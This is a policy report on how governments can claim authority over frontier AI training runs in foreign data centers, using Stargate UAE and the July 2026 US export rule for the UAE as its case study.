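# Frontier AI training in third countries and the reach of safety governance

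## What frontier training needs and how a government can claim authority over it

Companies build the most capable AI models in data centers, which hold large numbers of specialised chips and the equipment to power and cool them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the United States has 54% of the world's computing capacity. But since 2025, US companies and Gulf states have been building very large data centers in the Gulf, including a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. In *From Crude to Compute*, Soliman (2025) expects the region to become a third major center of computing after the United States and China.

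A government needs some legal link to a model's training if it wants to learn about the training, test the resulting model or halt the work. When the developer, the data center and the chips are all in one country, it hardly matters which link the government relies on. Building the data center abroad splits these links between countries. Chips that a US company designed may sit in an Emirati data center that a second company runs, and serve a customer in a third country.

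### Training and inference

A language model is a long list of numbers called weights. Large models have tens or hundreds of billions of them. Training is the search for good values for these weights. The chips compare the model's predictions with the actual text in a batch, calculate a small correction for each weight, apply the corrections, and repeat the process with new batches for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model. When someone sends a question, the chips compute an answer without changing the weights. Any data center with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run inference.

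A frontier training run is the training of a model at or near the largest scale yet attempted. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds the condition that the model may threaten national or international security. Scale is the easier condition to apply, because nobody knows for certain what a model can do before it is trained.

Developers use their chips both to train models and to run them. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing for research and training and the other half for inference, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI computing. In 2024, most of its research and training computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. The size of a data center therefore shows what someone could train there, but not what anyone is training.

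### How large the largest runs are

The usual measure is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic step on a chip, such as a multiplication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes the total number of operations, which describes a training run, from the number per second, which describes the hardware. A cluster of chips that sustained 10^20 FLOP per second would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours and 10^26 in just under twelve days.

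The largest known training run produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and used about 5x10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch estimates that the run took the equivalent of 246 million hours on an H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, and cost about $490 million. Much of this is based on xAI's own public statements, which are often vague, so the estimates are quite uncertain.

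The record is also old. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) already ranked Grok 4 first in September 2025, and noted that developers often do not disclose exact figures. A year later Epoch still ranked it first, even though it estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. The closed models of 2026 seem to have no comparable public estimate, and some of them are probably larger. Estimates for earlier closed models are imprecise. Epoch gives Claude Opus 4, from the US developer Anthropic, 1.5x10^26 FLOP, but labels the number "speculative" and thinks the true value is probably between 5x10^25 and 2x10^26. A legal threshold of 10^26 would fall inside that range, so an outsider could not tell which side of it the model was on.

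### Why the chips sit close together

At 246 million chip-hours, the Grok 4 run would take one H100 some 28,000 years and ten thousand H100s almost three. Developers cannot wait that long, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. Epoch calculates that a run stops being worthwhile beyond about nine months. Finishing the Grok 4 run in nine months would take roughly 37,000 chips, and finishing it in a hundred days would take about 100,000.

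A training run's power demand depends on how many chips it uses. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch roughly doubles that to account for switches and other equipment, then adds a fifth for cooling and power conversion. That comes to about 1.7 kilowatts per chip, or 170 megawatts for 100,000 chips at full draw. A run five times larger, on the same chips and in the same hundred days, would need about 850 megawatts. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but the demand would still be in the hundreds of megawatts.

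The chips also have to exchange results constantly. In the common method, data parallelism, groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and work on different text, then pool their corrections before any group starts the next batch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) works through the example of one of Meta's Llama models, in which the groups pool corrections about every six seconds and each exchange involves some 800 gigabytes. If the transfer took a minute, the chips would be idle for most of the run and training would take about ten times as long.

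Chips can be "close together" and still occupy several buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) explains that a cluster of 100,000 chips inevitably does. The paper's design keeps each copy of the model inside one building, where delays are shortest, and sends only the pooled corrections between buildings.

Researchers disagree about how far apart the buildings can be. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch, says in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that every extra connection adds delay, and that over long distances even the speed of light in a cable becomes a limit. Yet Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* rejects the conventional view that a large run needs one contiguous site, and sketches a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometer fiber network. *Mechanisms to Verify* considers a method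 that exchanges a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often. Each worker would then need only about 13 megabytes per second, roughly a good home connection, though the paper gives a large margin of error. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) expects power shortages to keep pushing developers to spread their runs across sites.

Training at a single site is convenient but probably not necessary. If a developer split a run between two countries, each government could shut down only the part in its own territory.

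### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty begins. The EU has one at 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order set one at 10^26, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists that order as revoked. Belfield explains that regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but developers often discover those only after training, when someone may already have stolen or misused the model. Training compute is a rough proxy for these capabilities that a developer can calculate in advance. A threshold also spares small developers, who use far less compute.

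The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows quickly. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 81 such models by the end of 2028, and 165 above the EU's threshold.

Ansari's more basic objection is that a developer can train a smaller model and make up the difference at inference, by letting it reason for longer or sampling many answers. A capability that would have taken 10^26 FLOP of training might then take only 10^24. None of the threshold rules Ansari surveys imposes a duty on inference. This is a serious weakness if thresholds are meant to be a complete system of control, but less so if they are a first filter, which is how Ansari would keep them.

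For data centers abroad, the more pressing weakness is the lack of independent evidence. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no threshold regime has an independent technical means of checking that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has reported every run it should have. A government must get the figure from the developer or whoever runs the chips, and it needs authority over at least one of them to require it.

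### Five bases of authority

International law recognises several grounds on which a state may claim jurisdiction. Richardson and colleagues discuss two that matter for data centers. The territorial principle covers conduct on a state's soil or with substantial effects there, and the nationality principle covers a state's citizens and companies wherever they act. Together with the exporter's control over chip sales, these grounds give governments five practical links to AI training.

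The most familiar is territory. The United Arab Emirates can regulate a data center in Abu Dhabi because it stands in Abu Dhabi.

A second government can claim authority over a training run because the developer is based in its country. The US government could require a Californian company to report a training run in the Gulf, just as it could for a run in Texas.

A government can also claim authority over a data center's operator, the company that runs it day to day, if that company is based in its country. If a US cloud company runs a site in Brazil, the US government could order it to hand over records about a customer there. Several countries, including the United States and China, already have laws that compel their companies to produce data wherever they store it. Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators could also verify AI companies' claims about their chip use and enforce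 rules against those companies.

A government can use chip origin to claim authority over training by setting conditions on the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, could license a shipment to Saudi Arabia on condition that the buyer accepts inspections. Belfield proposes a whole regime based on such conditions, in which only those who submit to oversight receive advanced chips.

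The last link is the market. The EU can set conditions for a model on sale in Germany even if a company trained it in Abu Dhabi, because the sale and its effects take place in Europe.

Each link supports different orders, assuming that the government has a law in place to use it:

| Basis | Demand information | Test the model | Enter the site | Stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Yes, from anyone on site | Yes, while the weights are there | Yes | Yes |
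| Developer's home | Yes | Yes | Only if the host agrees | Yes, by an order to the company |
| Operator's home | Yes, on customers and chip use | Rarely, since the customer controls the model | Only if the host agrees | Yes, if the operator cuts the customer off |
| Chip origin | As a license condition | As a license condition | As a license condition, if the host agrees | Indirectly, by refusing more chips |
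| Market | Yes, from a developer that wants to sell | Yes, before or after the sale | No | No, but it can block the sale |

Only the host state can send in inspectors or cut the power without asking another state. The exporter has the most control before delivery, because installed chips keep working after it refuses the next license. Richardson and colleagues therefore see operators as a complement to export controls, since an order to the operator can affect chips exported years ago. The market link gives the EU nothing to block if a developer keeps a model for its own use or sells it only elsewhere.

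A government can also have a claim without having control. Several governments may have a claim on one building, and Richardson and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on enforcement power, existing agreements between states and whether the company cooperates. Washington could order a US operator in the Gulf to cut off a customer while the host government orders it to keep the service running, and the operator would have to disobey one of them.

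AI safety institutes, which are government bodies, usually test models for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Most of their access is voluntary, so a developer could refuse it. Belfield's 2024 list of the institutes' international network includes no Gulf member.

### Location, provider and chip vendor

Related research treats the same problem as one of sovereignty. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), ask how much AI computing a country has on its territory, what nationality the data centers' owners are, and what nationality the chip vendors are. These three levels correspond closely to territory, operator's home and chip origin, although a data center's owner and operator may be different companies.

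Who appears to be in charge depends heavily on the level. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the study found public cloud sites with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 with hardware for training and nine with hardware for inference only. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries remain if the provider must also be domestic. Most of the chips come from Nvidia. The study covers nine large public cloud providers, so it misses smaller local ones.

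Hawkins and colleagues leave out the developer and the market, which makes sense for a study of infrastructure. But the developer is often the most important party in a training run, and it often does not own the building. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch's table of the largest data centers lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, the Memphis site, and its competitor Anthropic as the user.

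### Three users of one building

Suppose a US developer trains a model in Abu Dhabi, in a data center that a US cloud company runs with US-designed chips. The US government can claim authority over the training run through the developer, the operator and the chips, and the host government can claim it because the data center is on its territory. Moving the run abroad takes away the US government's right to enter the data center but perhaps little else, provided that US law covers what US companies do overseas.

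If a company from Singapore rents the same chips, Washington can no longer give orders to the developer. It can still act through the operator, but only if the operator knows who the customer is and roughly what the customer is doing. Singapore can claim authority over the developer, but what it can do with that authority depends on its own law.

If an Emirati developer uses the site, the United Arab Emirates can claim authority over both the territory and the developer, while the United States can still claim it through the American operator and the chips. If an Emirati company also runs the site, the United States can rely only on the chips, and on access to the American market if the developer wants customers there.

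The three cases differ in who could order the training run disclosed, tested or stopped, even though all three are the same distance from the United States. In each case, that depends on whether a government with a claim to authority has a law that uses that claim, and whether the company given the order would have to obey.

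## Stargate UAE: who owns it, who runs it and what it could train

The best-known project of this kind is Stargate UAE, an AI chip cluster that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi. It is mainly a case of a US developer working abroad, although foreign customers or an Emirati developer might one day use the site.

### The campus and its first phase

People often confuse the two projects that share the site, as Andrea Zanon, a business adviser, points out in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National. The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centers on about 26 square kilometers. Donald Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended its unveiling on May 15, 2025. Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster, is the first phase of that plan. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, published a week after the unveiling, gave 2026 as the date for the first 200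 megawatts. Zanon writes that everything beyond the first phase is still only planned.

A news story about "Stargate UAE" can therefore mean 200 megawatts, 1 gigawatt or 5 gigawatts, and sources give similar costs for different sizes. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) applies the minister's figure to a 5-gigawatt project, while Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* gives $30 billion as the cost of the 1-gigawatt cluster alone. Reuters is probably right, because *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, in Epoch AI's directory of large data centers, puts the capital cost of 1 gigawatt at $37.9 billion. At that rate, the whole 5-gigawatt campus would cost about $190 billion.

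### Who builds it, runs it and owns it

The partners announced that the Emirati AI company G42 would build the cluster and that OpenAI and the US cloud company Oracle would operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco the networking equipment. The Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) names Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company, as the site's developer.

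"Operate" could mean running the building, including its power, cooling and guards; running the servers; or deciding which programs run on them. Khazna probably looks after the building, Oracle the servers and OpenAI the models, but the partners have not published a contract that confirms this.

Ownership of the chips is also uncertain. Epoch AI lists G42 as the "likely" owner and OpenAI as the user. It adds that reported export agreements could allow G42, Oracle or both to acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The difference matters to the US government. If Oracle owns the chips, a US company holds both the hardware and the customer's account. If G42 owns them, Washington can still give orders to Oracle as an operator, but G42 might replace Oracle and keep the chips.

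G42 is close to the Emirati state. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it, according to Reuters. He also chairs Abu Dhabi's council for AI and advanced technology. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, is one of the company's backers, and Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in 2024, according to the Ukrainian news site UA.News. If the Emirati government wanted to restrict what happens at the site, it would meet little resistance from G42, the landlord, because a senior Emirati official controls the company. But the government may not want to restrict a project it has promoted so heavily.

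The two sides also invest in each other. In return for US chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and put money into Stargate's American data centers. Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi mientras busca miles de millones* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on November 2, 2026, while the company was seeking billions of dollars from Emirati state investors. One of those investors is MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that already backs OpenAI. If Washington and Abu Dhabi gave OpenAI conflicting orders about the cluster, the company would risk losing Emirati investment as well as the data center.

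OpenAI may not be the campus's only user. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the two governments reserve the computing for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. Both kinds of company rent chips to others, so a developer from a third country could in principle train there as a customer. The governments promise to "enhance" the checks on who gets access, but do not describe them.

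### Whether the first 200 megawatts is running

The first 200 megawatts was probably not running in late November 2026. Epoch AI's November 23 update still listed the site as under construction, with no working capacity, and no partner appears to have announced that it has started.

In December 2025, Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, said that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kamel. By February 2026, the contractor ALEC had put up the building structures and was installing electrical and mechanical systems, according to a stock exchange filing reported in Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. In May, the Emirati ambassador in Washington said that the first advanced chips had reached the country and that the 200 megawatts would come online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest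 AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

In September, the last month of the third quarter, Reuters still described the first 200 megawatts as due that year. Zanon wrote in October that it was unclear how far the work had progressed. On November 4, OpenAI's regional policy lead spoke to WAM, the Emirati state news agency, about infrastructure, energy and the new agreements, but *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (WAM, 2026) does not quote him on a start date.

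Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that officials promised 500 megawatts before the end of the year. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, and the article also gives the wrong year for Trump's 2025 visit, so 200 megawatts is the safer figure.

Epoch AI expects the first two buildings to be operational in December 2026 and the full gigawatt in January 2028. The latest satellite image in its entry dates from November 2025, when two buildings were partly complete and there was no clear sign of others. Epoch estimated the December date by comparing the two buildings with a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman, which was more than a year late.

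Satellite images are still among the few checks that do not depend on the partners' own statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one of several methods for verifying future AI agreements. The images can show that a building has a roof and cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are training a model.

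### Training or inference

No partner appears to have said publicly that the cluster will train frontier models, and none appears to have ruled it out.

Most public statements from the project's partners and the U.S. government suggest that the cluster will be used for inference. OpenAI writes that it could serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population. The U.S. Department of Commerce makes a similar point about services with short delays. Being close to users shortens their wait for an answer but matters little for training. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to advanced models.

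The November agreements also cover the use of models. GPT models will run inside the UAE for ADNOC, the state oil company, according to Infobae. A pilot for the Abu Dhabi government already helps officials check food imports, using chips in Emirati data centers. The pilot does not show that Stargate is running, because the country had a couple of thousand AI chips before the project began.

OpenAI describes Stargate as a way to build "frontier-scale" computing around the world, and the chips can be used for both training and inference. A developer could switch a cluster between the two by changing the software, if the network between the chips is fast enough. The partners could build a cheaper network if they wanted only inference, and they have not published the network's design.

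Even a cluster that only runs trained models has some bearing on safety oversight. To run a model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI must put a copy of the weights, probably encrypted, on machines there. The Emirati government would then have a territorial claim over a finished frontier model, even if none of the training took place there.

### How long a frontier run would take

If OpenAI did use the first 200 megawatts for training, the length of a run would depend on the number of chips, their speed and their utilization, which is the share of that speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data or for one another. Suppose that the buildings hold 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, that each can perform 2.5x10^15 FLOP per second, and that utilization is 35%:

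100,000 x 2.5x10^15 x 0.35 = about 8.8x10^19 FLOP per second

At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 13 days. A run of 5x10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, would take about 66 days.

The same sum for other sizes of cluster gives:

| Chips | Where the number comes from | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5x10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | US export approval for G42 in 2025 | 4 days | 38 days | 189 days |
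| 100,000 | First 200 MW | 32 hours | 13 days | 66 days |
| 500,000 | 1 GW with the same chips | 6 hours | 2.6 days | 13 days |
| 800,000 GB300 equivalents | Epoch AI's projection for 1 GW | 4 hours | 1.7 days | 8 days |

The chip count is the weakest input. It seems to come from a Reuters report of May 2025, which SiliconANGLE (2025) repeats with the words "it's believed", and no partner appears to have confirmed it. But the count is consistent with the power supply. Two hundred megawatts divided among 100,000 chips is 2 kilowatts each. Judging by rack figures from the cloud company Verda, a GB300 draws up to 1.4 kilowatts by itself. That leaves a plausible 0.6 kilowatts per chip for processors, switches and other equipment.

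Epoch AI's estimate implies the same count. It puts the first 200 megawatts at 253,000 H100 equivalents, measured in operations on 8-bit numbers. An H100 performs about 2x10^15 of these per second and a GB300 about 5x10^15, so 253,000 H100s are equivalent to roughly 100,000 GB300s. This checks the arithmetic more than it provides independent evidence, because Epoch also starts from the 200 megawatts that the partners announced.

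The sum uses a speed of 2.5x10^15 FLOP per second per chip, half of what NVIDIA advertises. NVIDIA lists 360 petaFLOP per second for a rack of 72 chips working with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Verda gives 180 petaFLOP per second for the same rack "without sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips part of the arithmetic because a fixed share of the weights is zero. Training runs can rarely use it, so the lower figure is the right one. A developer that trained in 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the time, though it would probably keep some steps in 16-bit.

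The 35% is an assumption. At 25%, the run of 5x10^26 FLOP would take 93 days, and at 45% it would take 51.

The full gigawatt would supply five times the power, which would make a training run five times faster with the same chips. Epoch AI projects an eightfold increase, which implies that later buildings will hold more efficient chips.

The calculation also assumes that every chip works on one run from start to finish. In practice, OpenAI also needs chips for inference and experiments, a run would lose time to broken chips and restarts, and the chips may arrive in batches. In November 2025, the US government approved the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s for G42. At 2 kilowatts each, these would use only about 70 of the 200 megawatts. A US rule of July 2026 has since loosened the limits.

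None of this affects whether Stargate UAE could train models above the legal compute thresholds. Even 35,000 chips could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in four days and reach 10^26 FLOP in under six weeks.

Whether the cluster could train a frontier model is less clear, because the largest training runs keep growing. If the largest run grew fivefold in the year after Grok 4, it would reach 2.5x10^27 FLOP. 100,000 GB300s would need about eleven months for that, two months longer than Epoch AI's limit for a worthwhile run. The first 200 megawatts could therefore repeat the largest known run of 2025 in about ten weeks and still be too small for the largest runs of 2026. The full gigawatt could finish the 2.5x10^27 FLOP run in about six weeks, but by 2028 the leading developers may be doing even larger runs. OpenAI would then be more likely to use Abu Dhabi for smaller models, for experiments,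 or as one part of a run spread over several sites.

### The war and the revised plan

The plan for a single giant campus predates the war that began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran responded with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, these attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, said it had struck the Bahrain site because the site helped provide intelligence to the US military, according to EnterpriseAM, a business news service. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its Emirati zones.

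In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The video included a map of the site, whose location was not publicly known. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the complex is under construction near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and had come under attack.

Construction continued. The companies took steps to protect workers at the height of the war, according to people who spoke to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. But Emirati officials had begun reviewing the design, and in September six people familiar with the project told Reuters the government was revising it. Four of them said the campus would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Some would be underground, and officials were considering putting the facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's,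 inside mountains. The new design also includes air defenses such as interceptors and jamming equipment.

G42 told Reuters that the work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under "continuous review" for security and resilience, which is not quite a denial. OpenAI said that it was making good progress on infrastructure. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan or how the changes would affect costs and dates. Its sources spoke anonymously, but they included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, and the Emirati ambassador had already said publicly in May that the country would harden its data centers.

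The first phase will probably stay where it is, with some added protection, as two of Reuters' sources expected only the rest of the campus to move. The run-time estimates for 200 megawatts and 1 gigawatt would then still hold, and the dispersal would affect the other 4 gigawatts, which nobody has started to build.

The danger has not passed. In October, Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guard, warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if the fighting resumed. Shortly before Altman attended a conference in Abu Dhabi in November, ExxonMobil and Chevron cancelled their executives' trips to it for security reasons.

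### What dispersal does to a training run

Splitting up clusters can reduce performance, as Zanon argues, but the loss might be modest in a country as small as the UAE.

Distance itself causes little delay. The mountains of Fujairah and Ras Al Khaimah are roughly 200 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, and a signal in an optical fiber covers that in about a thousandth of a second. In the Llama example, the chips exchanged corrections only about once every six seconds.

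The amount of data is a bigger problem. A link between two sites would have to carry 6.4 terabits per second to move the 800 gigabytes of one such exchange in a second. A modern long-distance fiber pair can carry more than this, so the developer would need dedicated cables but no new technology. A larger model would need more capacity, and faster chips would finish each batch sooner and exchange data more often. The developer could then pool corrections less often, at some risk to the model's quality.

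Each site could also be large enough to complete a training run without a connection to the others. If the government divided the remaining 4 gigawatts among eight sites, each would have 500 megawatts, enough to power about 250,000 GB300s. A site of that size could complete a run of 5x10^26 FLOP in under four weeks.

Dispersal would certainly cost more. Every site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, as Zanon notes, and air defenses would have more places to protect. But a strike would do less damage. If each site held complete copies of the model, a training run could continue more slowly on the remaining sites after one was lost.

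That resilience would also make it harder for a government to stop the run. The government would have to cut off every site or reach the people who control the software. Inspectors would have more buildings to visit, some of them underground.

The war gives developers another reason to keep copies of a model's weights elsewhere. During training, they regularly save the current weights so that they can resume after a failure. After Amazon's losses, OpenAI would be unwise to keep the only copy of a valuable model in Abu Dhabi. But if another copy is in Texas, switching off the Abu Dhabi cluster only interrupts the run, because OpenAI can continue it on other chips.

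### Who could enter, inspect or switch off the cluster

The Emirati government could enter the site without another state's permission. In November 2026, its head of cyber security, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, said that data centers must be secured "as sovereign assets", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). He included the substations and cable routes that serve them, and every supplier with remote access. Those suppliers would presumably include Oracle and OpenAI.

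US officials would need Emirati consent. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to stop smugglers from diverting US technology, as EnterpriseAM notes. That officer might ask to count the chips, but finding out what the chips are computing would take other skills and probably another legal basis.

A visit alone would reveal little, since a rack of chips looks the same during training and inference. An inspector would need usage records, access to the software or help from OpenAI's staff. Jesse Marks, who runs a research and advisory firm, told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data center can in theory see what runs inside it. But encryption and restricted accounts could keep G42 from seeing OpenAI's models even if it owns the machines.

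Several parties could switch the cluster off. OpenAI could end its own run from San Francisco, and Oracle could probably suspend OpenAI's access to the servers. The US government could try to order either company to act, if a law allowed it. Khazna could presumably cut the power to the building, and the Emirati government could order it to do so or have the electricity supply cut off. State-backed companies plan much of the country's power, and two of them, Taqa and Ewec, are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra specifically for data centers.

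The partners have not published the contracts that would set out who may use these powers and when. They have not disclosed whether OpenAI must tell G42 or the Emirati government before it starts a large training run, whether G42 may use part of the cluster for its own models, or whether Oracle's staff could keep the servers running if Khazna told them to stop. The agreement between the two governments may contain rules for inspections, but the public announcement mentions only preventing diversion and controlling access. A safety institute that wanted to examine a model on site would not know from the published documents whom to ask.

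## The July 2026 US export rule for the UAE: what it requires and what it leaves out

US export law covers Nvidia's most advanced chips even when the buyer is abroad, so the US government could make safety rules a condition of selling them to Abu Dhabi. In July 2026, BIS instead let the main buyers in the UAE receive the chips without a license. The rule strictly limits who may have the chips but contains almost nothing about which models may be trained on them.

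### From the 2025 framework to the 2026 rule

The two governments announced a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" in May 2025, when they unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. The public summary, the Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four paragraphs long. It mentions "robust US security standards" without listing them, and gives the governments 30 days to set up a working group.

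*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes a reported preliminary deal for up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with 100,000 for G42 and 400,000 for US companies building in the UAE. In October 2025, the US government had apparently still not authorized chip exports for Stargate UAE.

On November 19, the Commerce Department approved the sale of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s to G42, and the same number to Humain in Saudi Arabia. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS would monitor whether the companies met them, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). US companies also needed licenses for their own Emirati data centers, and getting them could take months.

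The war with Iran then strengthened the UAE's case. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, describes how Emirati officials lobbied the White House again after the war began. An American official told the Journal that the UAE had shown it was a reliable ally by fighting alongside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives military support and the UAE's commitment to preventing the "diversion and misuse" of US technology as reasons for the change, but does not include AI safety among them. It adds that the UAE has reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI data centers.

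### How the rule works

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the rule published in the Federal Register, took effect on July 10, 2026. US export law sorts countries into groups that determine which goods need a license. BIS removed the UAE from the groups for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missiles (D:4). It added the UAE to Country Group A:5, which includes close partners such as South Korea and many European countries. Membership gives access to generous license exceptions, though BIS limits the broadest one in the UAE to approved recipients.

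By itself, the move would also have removed the license requirement for advanced chips. BIS currently enforces that requirement mainly for countries in certain D groups, and exempts those that are also in A:5. The rule therefore keeps a license requirement specifically for the UAE.

Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that, for the most powerful chips, BIS bases that requirement on a worldwide one from January 2025, which the Trump administration has promised to replace and does not enforce worldwide. If BIS repealed the worldwide requirement, it would need to write a new one for the UAE.

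A supplier needs no license if the final recipient and every end user in the UAE are approved entities. The rule treats possible recipients as follows:

| Recipient in the UAE | License for advanced chips | End of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed | No date set |
| G42 and Core42 | Not needed | April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, X.AI and their subsidiaries | Not needed | No date set |
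| MGX | Needed, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | Not applicable |
| Anyone else | Needed, unless BIS adds the recipient to the list | Not applicable |

The rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved entity may receive.

The phrase "every end user" matters because several companies may share one data center. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues) advises suppliers to check all of them, not just the purchaser. The list does not name Khazna, which is developing the Stargate site. BIS extends approval to all subsidiaries of the US companies, but it names only Core42 and G42 Cloud Technology from the G42 group. Khazna might therefore need its own approval if it received or used the chips. The rule does not specify whether a customer who rents chips over a network counts as an end user.

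Other companies, including US companies such as Anthropic, can apply to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to notify the applicant. The rule does not require the Secretary to consult anyone with expertise in AI safety.

### What "become U.S. companies" could mean

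The approval for G42 and its cloud division, Core42, lasts 270 days. BIS says in its introduction to the rule that the two must apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. The regulation itself omits that phrase and ends the approval on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS". On a literal reading, G42 would therefore need BIS to act even if it had become a U.S. company. To be sure of an answer in time, the companies would have to apply by early March.

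BIS has not defined the term "US company". Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes the term to mean a company headquartered in the United States. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) considers other possibilities: incorporation in a US state, the sale of a majority stake to a US company, or a separate board under US control for the most sensitive parts of the business. Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM they had never seen such a condition.

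The evidence on G42's intentions is mixed. In July, people familiar with the discussions told the Wall Street Journal that Emirati officials had indicated G42 would become a US company with mostly American owners. In September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about a sale. But June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University's Centre for Digital Law, told EnterpriseAM that she expects Abu Dhabi to keep the approval without restructuring the company. G42 says only that it already has substantial US ties and will comply with the rules.

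G42 has a commercial reason to stay Emirati. It sells "sovereign AI", which lets governments use its computing while keeping legal and political control over their data and programs. US law enforcement can use a warrant to obtain data that an American company holds anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that US ownership would "fatally compromise" what G42 sells.

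The change could matter more for oversight of training than anything else in the rule. The United States now has authority over an Emirati developer mainly through its chips. If G42 became a US company, Washington could also give orders to the company itself, as it can to OpenAI. How well that would work depends on the arrangement. A US court could give orders to a holding company in Delaware, but the engineers and machines would still be in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati government could tell the engineers not to comply.

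The deadline also puts less pressure on the Emirati state than on G42, because the approval for government agencies has no end date. A ministry could keep buying chips for its own use after April 2027, but it could not simply pass them to G42, since the approval excludes contractors and state-owned corporations.

### What the rule requires of someone training a model

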